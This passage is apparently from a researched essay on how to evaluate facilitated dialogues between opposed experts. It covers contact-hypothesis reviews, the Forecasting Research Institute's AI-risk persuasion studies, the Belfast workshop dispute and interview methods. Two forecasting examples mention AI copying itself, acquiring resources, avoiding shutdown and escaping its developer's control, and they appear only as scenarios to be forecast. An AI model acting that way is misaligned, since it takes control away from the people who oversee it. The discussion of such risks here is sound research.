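
Even the immediate effect was narrow. Santoro and Broockman found no reliable change in any of the nine democracy-related outcomes they measured, including policy views, support for cooperation between the parties, and willingness to vote against a candidate from one's own party who broke democratic norms. For someone evaluating an expert workshop, this matters as much as the fading, because a sharp rise in warmth isn't evidence that policy preferences have changed.

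The second experiment, with 338 people, varied the topic. Talking about a perfect day again made people warmer, by 0.41 standard deviations. But explaining what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other one had no statistically significant effect on warmth. Those who praised their own party also felt much less listened to.

This is discouraging for workshops, which exist to discuss disagreements. Experts on missile defence can't replace that discussion with an uncontroversial topic such as their perfect Sunday. However, each topic had only about 85 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Criticising the other party also made people more convinced that dialogue between the parties is important. The participants were strangers who talked about politics for about 15 minutes without a facilitator, and a facilitator might be most useful in that situation.

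Other effects have lasted longer. In Brazil, Blattner and Rasocha found that part of the effect they had measured remained after three months. The Jerusalem Post reported that Jewish and Arab teenagers in a programme of eight dialogue sessions, led by the neuroscientist Ruth Feldman, had kept their gains seven years later. The evidence that longer programmes have more lasting effects is mixed. In one of the experiments that Lowe reviewed, the Norwegian army randomly assigned some male recruits to share rooms with women during an eight-week boot camp, which is more contact than most dialogues provide. The men's attitudes became more egalitarian, but the effect had gone six months later.

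Whether a change in thinking lasts may depend more on the surroundings people return to than on how long they were away. Santoro and Broockman had predicted that the effects in their study would fade, partly because participants would go back to the social surroundings that had polarised them. Rouhana explains unlearning in a similar way. *Sustaining Social Cohesion* (2026) evaluates ten US-funded peacebuilding projects in Colombia, Nigeria, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zimbabwe. It attributes lasting change partly to the rules and organisations that people create during a project, which can keep them working together after the project closes. An expert dialogue could do something similar by setting up a joint working group, but an evaluator would then have to separate the workshop's effect from the working group's.

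A questionnaire on the last day of a workshop measures learning at its peak. Evaluators who can run only one follow-up will learn more about retention by waiting three to six months. If they can run two, they can compare the results to see how much learning has faded.

### Stricter reviews find smaller effects

Fisher and colleagues reviewed the research on dialogue as a whole, to avoid picking only the studies that supported a favourite conclusion. They concluded that most dialogues appeared to change participants for the better, and that empathy and trust usually increased when a dialogue focused on relationships. They were less confident about everything else. Few studies had measured changes in feelings and behaviour as well as in beliefs, studies of how long the changes lasted had conflicting results, and few researchers had used randomised experiments. It was also unclear whether participants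 who came to think better of the people in the room also thought better of the rest of those people's group.

Fisher and colleagues also could not explain how dialogue builds trust. They mention a dialogue between Georgians and Abkhaz after which trust had increased, but very little is known about why. That matters for judging facilitators, because a questionnaire would show the same increase whether trust grew over dinner or through a well-run session.

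The favourable findings also become weaker in stricter studies. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, and the average will be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Lowe therefore included only preregistered experiments, whose researchers had publicly recorded their main outcomes before analysing the data. For comparison, Lowe cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Pettigrew and Tropp and an earlier one by Clochard, which Clochard has since extended to 61 papers in *Reducing Prejudice*.

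| Review | Studies | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515, few of them randomised | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39 |
| Clochard, earlier version | 44 papers | 0.22 |
| Clochard, newer version | 61 papers | about 0.3 |
| Lowe | 41 preregistered experiments | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 for contact combined with something else, such as training |

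Clochard's newer average is about three times Lowe's, but Clochard reports worrying signs of publication bias, so Lowe's figures are probably a better guide to what organisers should expect. Lowe's average effect of 0.08 is about enough to raise the share of people who give a friendly answer from 50% to 54%. Lowe also estimates that roughly a quarter of future programmes would make attitudes slightly worse. With an average effect this small, an evaluator could learn almost nothing from two groups of ten experts.

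Psychologists have long held that contact works best when the two groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of authorities. Kelman's ground rules are meant to create some of these conditions. Yet in Lowe's review, in-person programmes that satisfied all four conditions did no better than the rest. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't guarantee a large effect, though experiments that deliberately varied one of them usually found that it helped. In Lowe's own experiment with cricket teams in India, playing alongside people from other castes improved relations, but playing against them did not.

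Contact also had a larger effect on how people treated the group members they had met than on how they treated the rest of the group. The difference was between 0.14 and 0.2 standard deviations, based on only about a dozen comparisons. In Iraq, Mousa assigned Christian footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams with Muslims. Six months after the league ended, those from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but they were no more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or donate to a mixed charity.

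### From students to senior experts

Almost everyone in these studies was a student, a villager or an ordinary citizen. The experiments in Lowe's review brought together groups divided by such things as religion, ethnicity or party, but none brought together experts from rival states. Whether the results apply to experts depends on how experts differ from these participants. The main evidence about senior participants comes from what facilitators such as Kelman and Rouhana observed in their own workshops.

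One difference between students and experts is how much they already know about the other side. A student who has never met anyone from the other side may learn more in a short meeting than an expert does in a whole weekend, because experts have usually read the other side's publications and may have met some of its people. This suggests that the experiments overstate what a workshop would do for experts. But they could also understate it, because, according to Rouhana, people who are motivated to learn about the other side and able to process complex political information are more likely to think an argument through. For example, an expert may see the importance of a remark about launch procedures that would mean nothing to a student.

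Experts also have positions to defend. A scholar who has argued for missile defence in three books will find it harder to change her mind than a student who first considered the question that morning, and harder still to admit it on a questionnaire. An adviser to a defence ministry may give the ministry's view, either because he shares it or because he worries about who will read his answers. Fisher and colleagues describe a dilemma, identified by Herman Kraft, in which closeness to officials gives participants information and influence but inhibits critical thinking. If so, the people best placed to pass on what they learn may be the least likely to show any change.

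Anonymous questionnaires protect participants much less in a small workshop than in a large study. If only one of ten participants is a retired admiral, his answer to a question about military service will identify him, and his handwriting or a distinctive opinion might too. Participants who could lose a security clearance or be accused of disloyalty at home have good reason to answer cautiously, which could hide what they learned. If experts from one country face harsher penalties for an unwelcome opinion, their answers may change less than the other side's even when they have learned just as much.

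There is still a good case for using the experiments, because senior people do not seem immune to the forces that make effects fade. The Israelis and Palestinians in whom Rouhana noticed unlearning included high-ranking people, who went home to the same news as everyone else. It would be strange to assume, without evidence, that a general retains everything from a weekend when students forget much of what they learn.

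The problem of generalisation, however, may matter less for experts. If a student comes to like four Palestinians but not Palestinians in general, the programme has largely failed, because she may never see those four again. In a field with only a few dozen specialists on each side, workshop participants are a large share of the field. Rouhana notes that participants later called each other about conferences, meetings and interviews. Two arms control experts who trust only each other could still be useful to their governments in a crisis.

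The experiments are therefore a better guide to how to measure experts' views than to how much those views will change. An evaluator shouldn't promise a funder an improvement of 0.1 or 0.4 standard deviations based on experiments with football teams and video calls. But evaluators have at least as much reason with senior people to measure again after several months, to distrust answers that might please the organiser, and to avoid vague questions. Two analysts who both "somewhat agree" that an accidental launch is likely may have very different probabilities in mind, and either could change her estimate considerably without ticking a different box.

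## Measuring whether opposed experts change their estimates

An evaluator can ask experts for a probability, which is less vague than an answer like "somewhat agree." If an expert puts the chance of an event at 30% before a workshop and 20% afterwards, the evaluator knows which way her estimate moved and how far. If the outcome will be known soon, the evaluator can also wait and see whose estimate was closer.

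Comparing experts' estimates works only if everyone answers the same question. If asked "Will AI be a disaster?", each person has to decide what counts as a disaster and what period the question covers. Researchers who study AI risk therefore ask about specific events, such as AI reducing the human population below 5,000 by 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war and other threats. They worked in teams to refine their forecasts and the written reasons for them, and the institute gave prizes for good reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reported these final medians:

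| AI causes, by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10% of humans within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views, even though both had four months and good incentives to do so.

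Critics suggested that the discussion had been too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants may never have heard the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they had a dozen other questions to discuss. One participant complained that none of the experts knew much about machine learning, and another that people wrote fewer comments as the months went by. If the critics were right, a longer and better-run discussion between better-informed people should have brought the two sides closer.

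### Eight weeks with moderators

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics and eleven people who were worried about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. All eleven had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

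Participants received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with AI risk experts.

The moderators did much of what Kelman's facilitators did. They picked out the main disagreements, started online discussions about them, and stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", events that would change their estimates if they happened, or failed to happen, by 2030. The moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

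Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

| Camp | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

How much each camp moved depends on the measure. The concerned camp's median estimate moved 250 times as far as the sceptics' in percentage points, but both medians moved by a fifth of their starting values. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so even the direction of their change depends on which average the evaluator uses. Evaluators should choose the measure before they see the data.

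Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. The sceptics moved in no clear direction: five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error.

It is also unclear how much of this movement came from the discussion. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project started, and governments and the public were beginning to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six experts who lowered their estimates cited this response. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had reclassified some of the danger as an AI takeover that people might survive, and one gave no reason. Even for the three who cited the response to GPT-4, the effect of outside events is hard to separate from that of the project. One of them attributed a drop from 21% to 18% mainly to thinking harder about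 regulation, which the project may well have encouraged.

### What the two camps disagreed about

The camps agreed on more than their medians suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The concerned camp gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned camp and 2450 for the sceptics.

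Judging by their arguments, participants disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything that matters, how likely it was to develop goals that led to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A dispute about evidence underlay these disagreements. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned camp thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. The two sides also disagreed about whether many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, as sceptics thought, or go right for it to survive, as the concerned camp thought.

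The search for cruxes produced about 250 ideas, but none would resolve much of the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates. Most of that change would come from a negative answer, which would lower the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to about 23%.

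Some evidence would drive the camps further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what they would think if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The concerned camp would have found this very reassuring, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates. The most informative event for the sceptics was superforecasters becoming worried. Experts from rival states may likewise dismiss findings from each other's institutions. If so, a facilitator might achieve more by helping them agree on whose tests they would both believe than by presenting more evidence.

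*Why They Disagree*, a later working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The distinction is useful to evaluators because probability estimates capture only some disagreements. Two experts can give the same chance of an accident and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk.

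### Learning without convergence

At the end of the project, each participant listed the best arguments for both the sceptics and the concerned camp. Each camp's list of the other's arguments closely resembled the other's own list. Rosenberg and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. That seems right, although some participants complained that the other camp had misunderstood them.

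It is weaker evidence that anyone learned something. The sceptics had already spent months on the subject in the tournament and might have written much the same list in March. To measure learning, an evaluator should also collect these summaries before the first session, and ask members of the other side to grade them all without knowing who wrote them or when.

Still, people can learn a great deal from each other without converging. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, a worried expert puts it at 25%, and both accept a new finding that doubles the odds. The sceptic should move to about 0.2% and the worried expert to 40%. Both have learned the same fact and given it the same weight, but the gap between their estimates has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

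Lasting disagreement of this kind is compatible with a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that Aumann showed that rational people must end up with the same estimate if they start from the same prior probabilities and all know each other's current estimates and rationality. The sceptics and the concerned camp plainly did not start from the same assumptions about how the world changes, and rival experts probably won't either.

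Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the tournament didn't converge because they looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Reasonable disagreement could have produced the same final estimates.

An estimate can also stay the same because two changes cancel out. An expert might come to think that dangerous AI is more likely to appear than she had believed, but also that governments are more likely to contain it. Her overall estimate could then stay at 10%. Asking about each step separately would reveal both changes.

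*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports similar experiences among researchers who had run joint studies with people who disagreed with them. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers that the study classed as complicated. Some in the last group said that they now knew when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Asking only which theory they favoured would probably have missed this learning. The researchers were also describing projects they had worked hard on, so their answers may be too generous.

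### Checking estimates against events

Convergence does not always make estimates more accurate, since two sides can agree on a wrong answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term tournament questions resolved by mid-2025.

On AI, both groups had expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results that language models actually achieved on three standard tests:

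| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the two groups had converged on the midpoint between their forecasts in 2022, the superforecasters would have become more accurate on these questions and the experts less accurate. An evaluator who measured success by convergence would have counted both changes as progress. Being right about test scores doesn't mean the experts are right about extinction, but it is a good reason for any dialogue to include some questions whose answers can be checked within a year or two.

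The medians from 2022 and 2023 are also a poor guide to what either group believes now, because AI has advanced so much since. They are more useful as evidence about how people respond to argument.

### Predicting the other side's answers

Asking each side to predict the other's answers, as in the earlier missile defence example, also works with probabilities. The tournament included a version of this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters get feedback on existential risks very slowly and can't be paid in 2022 for being right about 2100. The institute therefore rewarded people for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

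Superforecasters predicted other people's forecasts better than experts did, but Hadshar notes that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. An evaluator should therefore score predictions about the other side separately, because otherwise participants who know their own colleagues well may appear to understand their opponents. According to the 2025 paper on the tournament, people who were strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. They may have assumed that others' views were closer to their own than they really were, which is the kind of mistake a dialogue ought to correct.

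To illustrate the scoring, suppose experts from countries A and B take part in a dialogue and privately estimate the chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control and kill at least 1,000 people before 2035. Five experts from B answer 5%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 30%, so their median is 10%. Before and after the workshop, an analyst from A gives her own estimate and predicts B's median.

| | Before | After |
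|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate | 40% | 40% |
| Her prediction of B's median | 40% | 15% |
| B's actual median | 10% | 12% |
| Her error, in percentage points | 30 | 3 |

She hasn't changed her mind about the risk, but she now knows that B's experts are much less worried than she is. Her error fell by 27 points. It would have fallen by 2 points even if she had kept her first prediction, because B's median moved towards that prediction. The other 25 points are due to her better prediction.

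For very small probabilities, ratios measure error better than percentage-point differences do. Someone who predicted a final median of 1% for the sceptics in 2023 would have been wrong by less than one percentage point, but by a factor of eight.

An analyst could pass this test by remembering estimates that B's experts had already announced. To prevent this, the evaluator can keep some questions out of the discussion, or ask how the other side would react to a particular event. In 2023, for example, a concerned participant who understood the sceptics should have predicted that most of them would ignore it if AI safety researchers changed their minds. Predicting reactions is harder than repeating numbers, and closer to what a government needs from an adviser.

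### An outside panel

None of these measures shows why an estimate changed. One way to rule out news as the cause is to survey people just before and after a short event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this with an audience at Harvard in March 2026, at an event that lasted about an hour. Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

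Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which is only one step on the scale, because people chose from seven ranges. The change happened within one evening, so news can't explain it, but politeness might, because the audience had just heard one of the researchers argue for a high estimate.

None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher estimate afterwards, compared with 29 of the other 79 participants. If experts had been as likely as the others to raise their estimates, the chance of none doing so would have been about 1%. This supports the suspicion that results from newcomers overstate the effect of discussion on experts' estimates. Two of the ten lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that the event made experts less worried.

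For a dialogue that lasts for months, the evaluator can instead recruit an outside panel of similar experts who don't attend, and ask them the same questions on the same dates. Suppose a panel of equally worried people had gone from 25% to 21% during April and May 2023. News and other outside influences would then explain about four of the five percentage points by which the concerned median fell, and the project would explain about one. If the panel had stayed at 25%, the evaluator could attribute all five to the project. Rosenberg and colleagues had to rely on participants' own explanations, and people are often wrong about why they changed their minds. Several concerned participants had said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet a few then lowered them because policymakers were paying more attention.

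Each country needs its own panel, since experts in the two countries may see the same export ban or AI accident very differently. Ideally, the organiser would randomly choose which experts attend and which join the panel.

A panel is cheap enough to be larger than the workshop. If the workshop has ten participants, a panel of 50 reduces the statistical uncertainty of the comparison by about 23% relative to a panel of ten. Even an infinitely large panel would reduce it by only 29%, because the workshop would still have only ten participants.

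### What these studies leave open

An outside panel can separate the effect of a dialogue from the effect of news, but it cannot isolate the facilitator's effect. All 22 participants in 2023 had moderators. A few video calls had no moderator, but there were too few to show what the moderators contributed. Comparing the project with the earlier tournament doesn't help much, because the participants, topics and hours also differed.

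The estimates were also unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues twice asked participants how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median answer was that these events would make catastrophe much more likely, but when they spent about an hour, it was that the events would make catastrophe less likely. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. A change measured after a workshop could easily be attributed to the workshop when an hour alone with the question would have produced it.

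Neither of the institute's studies brought together representatives of rival states. The participants disagreed about AI, but they had no governments to defend and no reason to fear that a frank estimate would help an enemy. The organisers had also chosen the 2023 participants for their willingness to collaborate. If experts from rival states give their government's position instead of their own estimate, a good score on the prediction test will show only that the other side knows that position.

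They might also disagree less about the technology. An American and a Chinese AI researcher who have read the same papers could both put the chance of a serious accident at 10% before they meet. Their estimates could not move any closer, but each researcher might still believe the other's colleagues think the risk is close to zero.

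## Interviewing participants afterwards

Probability estimates show what an expert believes on a particular date, but someone has to interview her to find out what she does with the belief afterwards. An analyst who learns how country B's experts see missile defence might never mention it to anyone, or she might raise it at a meeting three months later and get a paragraph of her ministry's advice rewritten.

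An interviewer can also follow up an unexpected answer. Suppose the analyst kept quiet when a colleague misdescribed B's position. A questionnaire might record that she had not shared what she learned, but in an interview she could explain why. Perhaps her minister had just called the dialogue naive, or perhaps she wrongly thought the confidentiality rule forbade her to mention anything she had heard. A facilitator could easily correct her misunderstanding of the rule, but could not change the minister's view.

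However, people can describe only the changes they have noticed, and Rouhana points out that views and even behaviour often change without full awareness. The analyst might put an idea from the workshop into a memo in May and believe she read it somewhere. She might also say she has always known that B fears a first strike, although she told an interviewer the opposite in January. Rouhana therefore suggests that researchers also analyse what participants write and say in public, which can be dated and doesn't depend on their memory.

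Participants' limited awareness also makes interviews a poor way to measure what the facilitator contributed. Participants will remember the moment when she stopped a shouting match. They are less likely to notice that the afternoon went well because she had scheduled the discussion of needs before the discussion of political constraints. Researchers who rely on interviews therefore tend to give too much credit to visible interventions and too little to preparation.

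### The Belfast workshop

The best-known dispute over a follow-up study concerns a workshop that two Yale professors, the psychologist Leonard Doob and the political scientist William Foltz, organised in 1972, the deadliest year of the Northern Ireland conflict. They brought 56 people from Belfast's Catholic and Protestant communities to Stirling in Scotland. The workshop combined methods from the Tavistock Institute in London and the National Training Laboratories in the United States, in which a group studies its own behaviour as it happens, including who takes charge and how the others react. This training is more personal than Kelman's method. The participants also planned organisations that they hoped to set up at home.

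In *The Impact of a Workshop upon Grass-Roots Leaders in Belfast*, Doob and Foltz (1974) interviewed 40 of the 56 participants nine months after the workshop. The interviews focused on changes participants had noticed in themselves, the organisations they had planned, and how effective they had been since returning. Doob and Foltz did not consider the results clear-cut. All the interviewees remembered the workshop as an impressive event, and many said it had helped them as people. It had also helped some participants develop or carry out their own plans despite intimidation.

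Boehringer, Bayley and colleagues, four critics based in Belfast, reached a much harsher verdict in *The Destructive Application of Group Techniques To a Conflict* (1974). They argued that the workshop's goals were poorly defined and contradicted each other, and concluded that it had therefore failed by its own standards and harmed many of the people who attended. Goals might conflict in such a workshop if, for example, an exercise that unsettles people in order to teach them about groups is a bad way to prepare them to start a joint organisation in a violent city.

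The organisers and consultants answered criticisms of the workshop's theory, design and research in *Rationale, Research, and Role Relations in the Stirling Workshop* (Alevy, Bunker and colleagues, 1974). They suggested that the two sides judged the workshop so differently partly because they had different roles and commitments. That is plausible, but it applies to the organisers as much as to their critics, since Doob and Foltz were assessing their own workshop. It also doesn't show how many of the 56 people were harmed.

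Both accounts could be largely true. In a group of 56, many people could benefit while many others suffered, and the same woman might value what she learned about herself but lose friends for having gone. It is harder to tell how many were harmed because 16 people were not interviewed. As a hypothetical example, if four of the 40 interviewees (10%) were harmed, and so were half of the missing 16, the figure for the whole group would be 12 out of 56, or 21%. Some of the 16 may have moved house, but people hurt by a workshop also have a reason to avoid talking about it.

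The uncertainty mattered because the workshop was influential. Twenty years later, Cornell (1994) wrote in *Prejudice Reduction Through Intergroup Contact in Northern Ireland* that many projects there still followed a model established after the workshop. They were based on the assumption that a short period of contact in an isolated place would improve relations between the communities.

### How an evaluation can detect damage

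An evaluator who wants to know about harm has to ask about it directly. A participant whose brother stopped speaking to her after Stirling could have truthfully answered questions about her personal growth, organisation and effectiveness without mentioning him. The researchers in Sierra Leone would not have discovered that reconciliation had worsened people's mental health if they had measured only forgiveness.

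Before the workshop, the organiser and evaluator can list what might go wrong. For experts from rival states, the list would include threats, the loss of a job or security clearance, a leak that embarrasses someone, and a participant going home more hostile than she came. After the workshop, the interviewer should ask every participant about each item. Writing the list in advance makes it harder for an organiser to decide later that an unwelcome result was a sign of healthy discomfort.

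Evaluators need a comparison to judge harm, just as they do to judge benefit. Many people in Belfast faced intimidation in 1972 and 1973 without having gone to Scotland. If a quarter of the participants had received threats, an evaluator would want to know how many similar community leaders who stayed at home had received them too. Even a single threat is good evidence of a connection if it mentions the workshop.

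A lack of complaints after a single small workshop is weak evidence of safety. If this kind of workshop seriously harms one participant in 20, there is about a 60% chance that nobody in a group of ten will be seriously harmed. With 40 people, the chance falls to about 13%. Organisers who run several workshops should therefore combine their records of harm, including reports from people who left early.

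Nine months is also a long time to wait if someone is in danger. Giving participants a short phone call within two weeks of the workshop, and the name of someone they can contact at any time, would help them more than a thorough interview the following year.

### What organisers and participants said after Oslo

Researchers in two studies asked people to look back on unofficial Israeli-Palestinian talks. For the first, *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) compiled a list of 79 projects from 1992 to 2004 and interviewed 19 people who had worked on such projects. They then held two group discussions with ten practitioners each, one in Istanbul for those who worked with the general public and one in Washington for those who worked with academics and other elites.

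The interviewer asked practitioners what a project was supposed to change, how its design would bring that about, and whether anyone had planned to carry the results beyond the participants. The interviewer also asked about unexpected effects and what the practitioners would now do differently. One of the most useful questions was how they knew whether this type of project had succeeded.

Of the 51 projects for elites and professionals, 38 aimed at a concrete outcome, such as ideas for the official negotiations. Yet most practitioners had only a vague idea of how their participants would influence anyone at home, and most showed little interest in how official politics worked. They had thought more about whom to invite, but they disagreed. One recommended inviting only elites, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third wanted journalists. Çuhadar and Dayton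 note that nobody had yet confirmed any of these theories.

The interviews also showed that some practitioners' projects did not match their own views of what caused the conflict, which a simple questionnaire would probably have missed. Of the 39 practitioners, 35 emphasised psychological causes, such as distrust and dehumanisation, while eight mentioned the occupation or the imbalance of power. One practitioner who considered the occupation an essential cause worked on a project about prejudice. Çuhadar and Dayton suggest that funding may explain some of these mismatches, because donors fund certain kinds of work more readily.

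Nearly half of the practitioners worried about the "usual suspects", the same people attending one dialogue after another, most of them already in favour of peacebuilding. This is a problem for evaluators as well as recruiters, because someone who has been to six dialogues may be unable to say which of them gave her an idea.

These admissions are fairly credible, because people who depend on donors have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own work. But the admissions are mainly evidence about planning, and a participant in a badly planned project could still have gone home and persuaded a minister.

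The other study, *Tracking for peace* (De Vries and Maoz, 2013), explored the thoughts, feelings and experiences of Israeli Jews who had taken part in unofficial talks with Palestinians. It identified obstacles that limited the talks' influence on political reality and recommended ways to overcome them. Participants are well placed to describe such obstacles because they had to explain themselves at home. Still, an interviewee who blames a hostile public for her silence may be right, or she may have learned little worth repeating. An evaluator would need to find out what she had learned before concluding that the public stopped her from using it.

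De Vries and Maoz heard from only one side, and the other side might have described different obstacles. In Çuhadar and Dayton's interviews, the practitioners who brought up the occupation and the imbalance of power were mostly Palestinian, with only a few Israelis and Americans. An evaluator who interviews only one delegation because it is easier to reach could get a lopsided account of what went wrong.

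### Unlearning between meetings

A participant's account also depends on when the interviewer asks for it, because participants can unlearn what they learned. Rouhana saw this in his continuing groups, whose members often had to relearn earlier insights when they met again. He blamed one-sided news at home, people's tendency to notice events that fit what they already believe, and their wish to see themselves and their own side in a good light. He also doubted that participants always wanted to apply what they had learned to the latest incident.

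Cornell describes how a Catholic who has met Protestants may later discard the pleasant parts of the encounter from memory and dwell on whatever confirmed her preconceptions, and her neighbours will agree with her. Someone who stays friends with a Protestant may decide that he is unlike other Protestants. If so, an interview nine months later is a good source on what the participant retained, but not on what happened in the room.

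Interviewers can look for unlearning by asking about events since the workshop. Rouhana suggests asking which incidents strengthened or weakened what participants had learned, and whether they found it difficult to hold on to. The answers still depend on self-awareness, so interviewers can usefully add a test question. For example, if country B tests a missile in July, four months after the workshop, the interviewer could ask an analyst from country A in August how B's experts would explain it. If she described B's fears accurately in March but can now give only her own government's explanation, she has probably unlearned something. She doesn't need to believe B's explanation to pass, and experts from B can grade her answer blind.

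When participants attend a series of meetings, the most informative time to interview them is just before the next meeting. Interviews right after each meeting could make it look as if participants were progressing steadily when they were only relearning what they had forgotten since the last one.

### Why people overestimate a workshop's impact

Organisers have motives to think well of their workshops, since they have spent other people's money and often built their careers on the method. Rouhana expected many of them to recognise this and try to resist it. He considered mistakes of perspective harder to avoid. A workshop is one of many activities connected with the conflict for most participants, but it may be the main one for the facilitator, who comes to see the whole conflict through it. She may then judge progress by how people get on in the room. Rouhana thought this might be why many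 facilitators did not bother to learn a conflict's history or follow its latest developments.

Facilitators can also overrate the influence of the people they have invited. Rouhana points out that a workshop has perhaps four to eight participants from each side, out of thousands who might have come. This objection is weaker in a technical field with only a few dozen specialists, but even there a few advisers compete with everyone else who advises the minister. The same biases could affect organisers' reviews of their own US–China nuclear talks.

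Besides wanting to justify their effort, participants may value a workshop for reasons unrelated to learning. Palestinians joined the high-level group that Rouhana ran with Kelman only on condition that the PLO approved and a PLO member took part. At the time, Israeli law prohibited Israelis from meeting PLO representatives, and the Palestinians wanted Israel to negotiate with the organisation directly. Just sitting down with members of the Israeli parliament was a political gain for them. Someone in that position could sincerely call the workshop a success even if nobody learned anything, so an interviewer should ask people why they came.

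Some participants have reasons to understate the impact of facilitated meetings. An adviser who has persuaded her ministry to change its position may not want to reveal that the idea came from a weekend meeting with the other side's experts.

### A procedure for interviews

Someone other than the facilitator should conduct the interviews. There is a precedent in Northern Ireland, where independent consultants evaluated 22 community relations projects. *For better or worse*, by Hughes and Knox, reviews the results. But the consultants worked for the Central Community Relations Unit, a public body committed to supporting such projects, so they were not fully independent. A contract can reduce this problem by guaranteeing payment and publication whatever the interviewer finds.

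Participants in dialogues between rival states have spent months learning to trust the facilitator, and they may tell an independent interviewer nothing. The facilitator can introduce the interviewer and then leave the room. It may also help to have one interviewer from each country, both using the same questions and checking each other's interpretation of the answers.

The schedule should be fixed before the workshop, so that nobody can choose a flattering date. A reasonable one would be:

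| When | Whom to interview | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| In the month before | Participants and colleagues who will not attend | What they think now, and how they would explain the other side's position |
| Within two weeks after | Participants, in a short call | Whether they have come to any harm, and what they remember of the discussion |
| Three to six months after | Participants and the same colleagues | When they used or held back an idea, and what has changed their thinking |
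| Just before the next meeting | Participants | How the other side would explain recent events |

With 12 participants and 12 colleagues, this comes to 60 full interviews and 12 short calls. If each full interview takes five hours to arrange, conduct, transcribe and analyse, they would take one person about seven and a half weeks. An evaluator with a smaller budget could drop the last round, but the interviews beforehand are worth keeping because without them the evaluator has only people's recollections of what they used to think.

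The wording of a question can suggest an answer. "How did the workshop help you understand B's concerns about missile defence?" assumes that it helped, and a polite participant will think of something. It is better to ask, "When did you last have to explain B's position on missile defence to someone at work?" The interviewer can then ask what the participant said, how the other person reacted, and where her view of B's position came from. If she mentions the workshop without prompting, her answer is stronger evidence than agreement with the first question would be. If she mentions a newspaper article, the interviewer has learned of a source that the first question would not have brought up.

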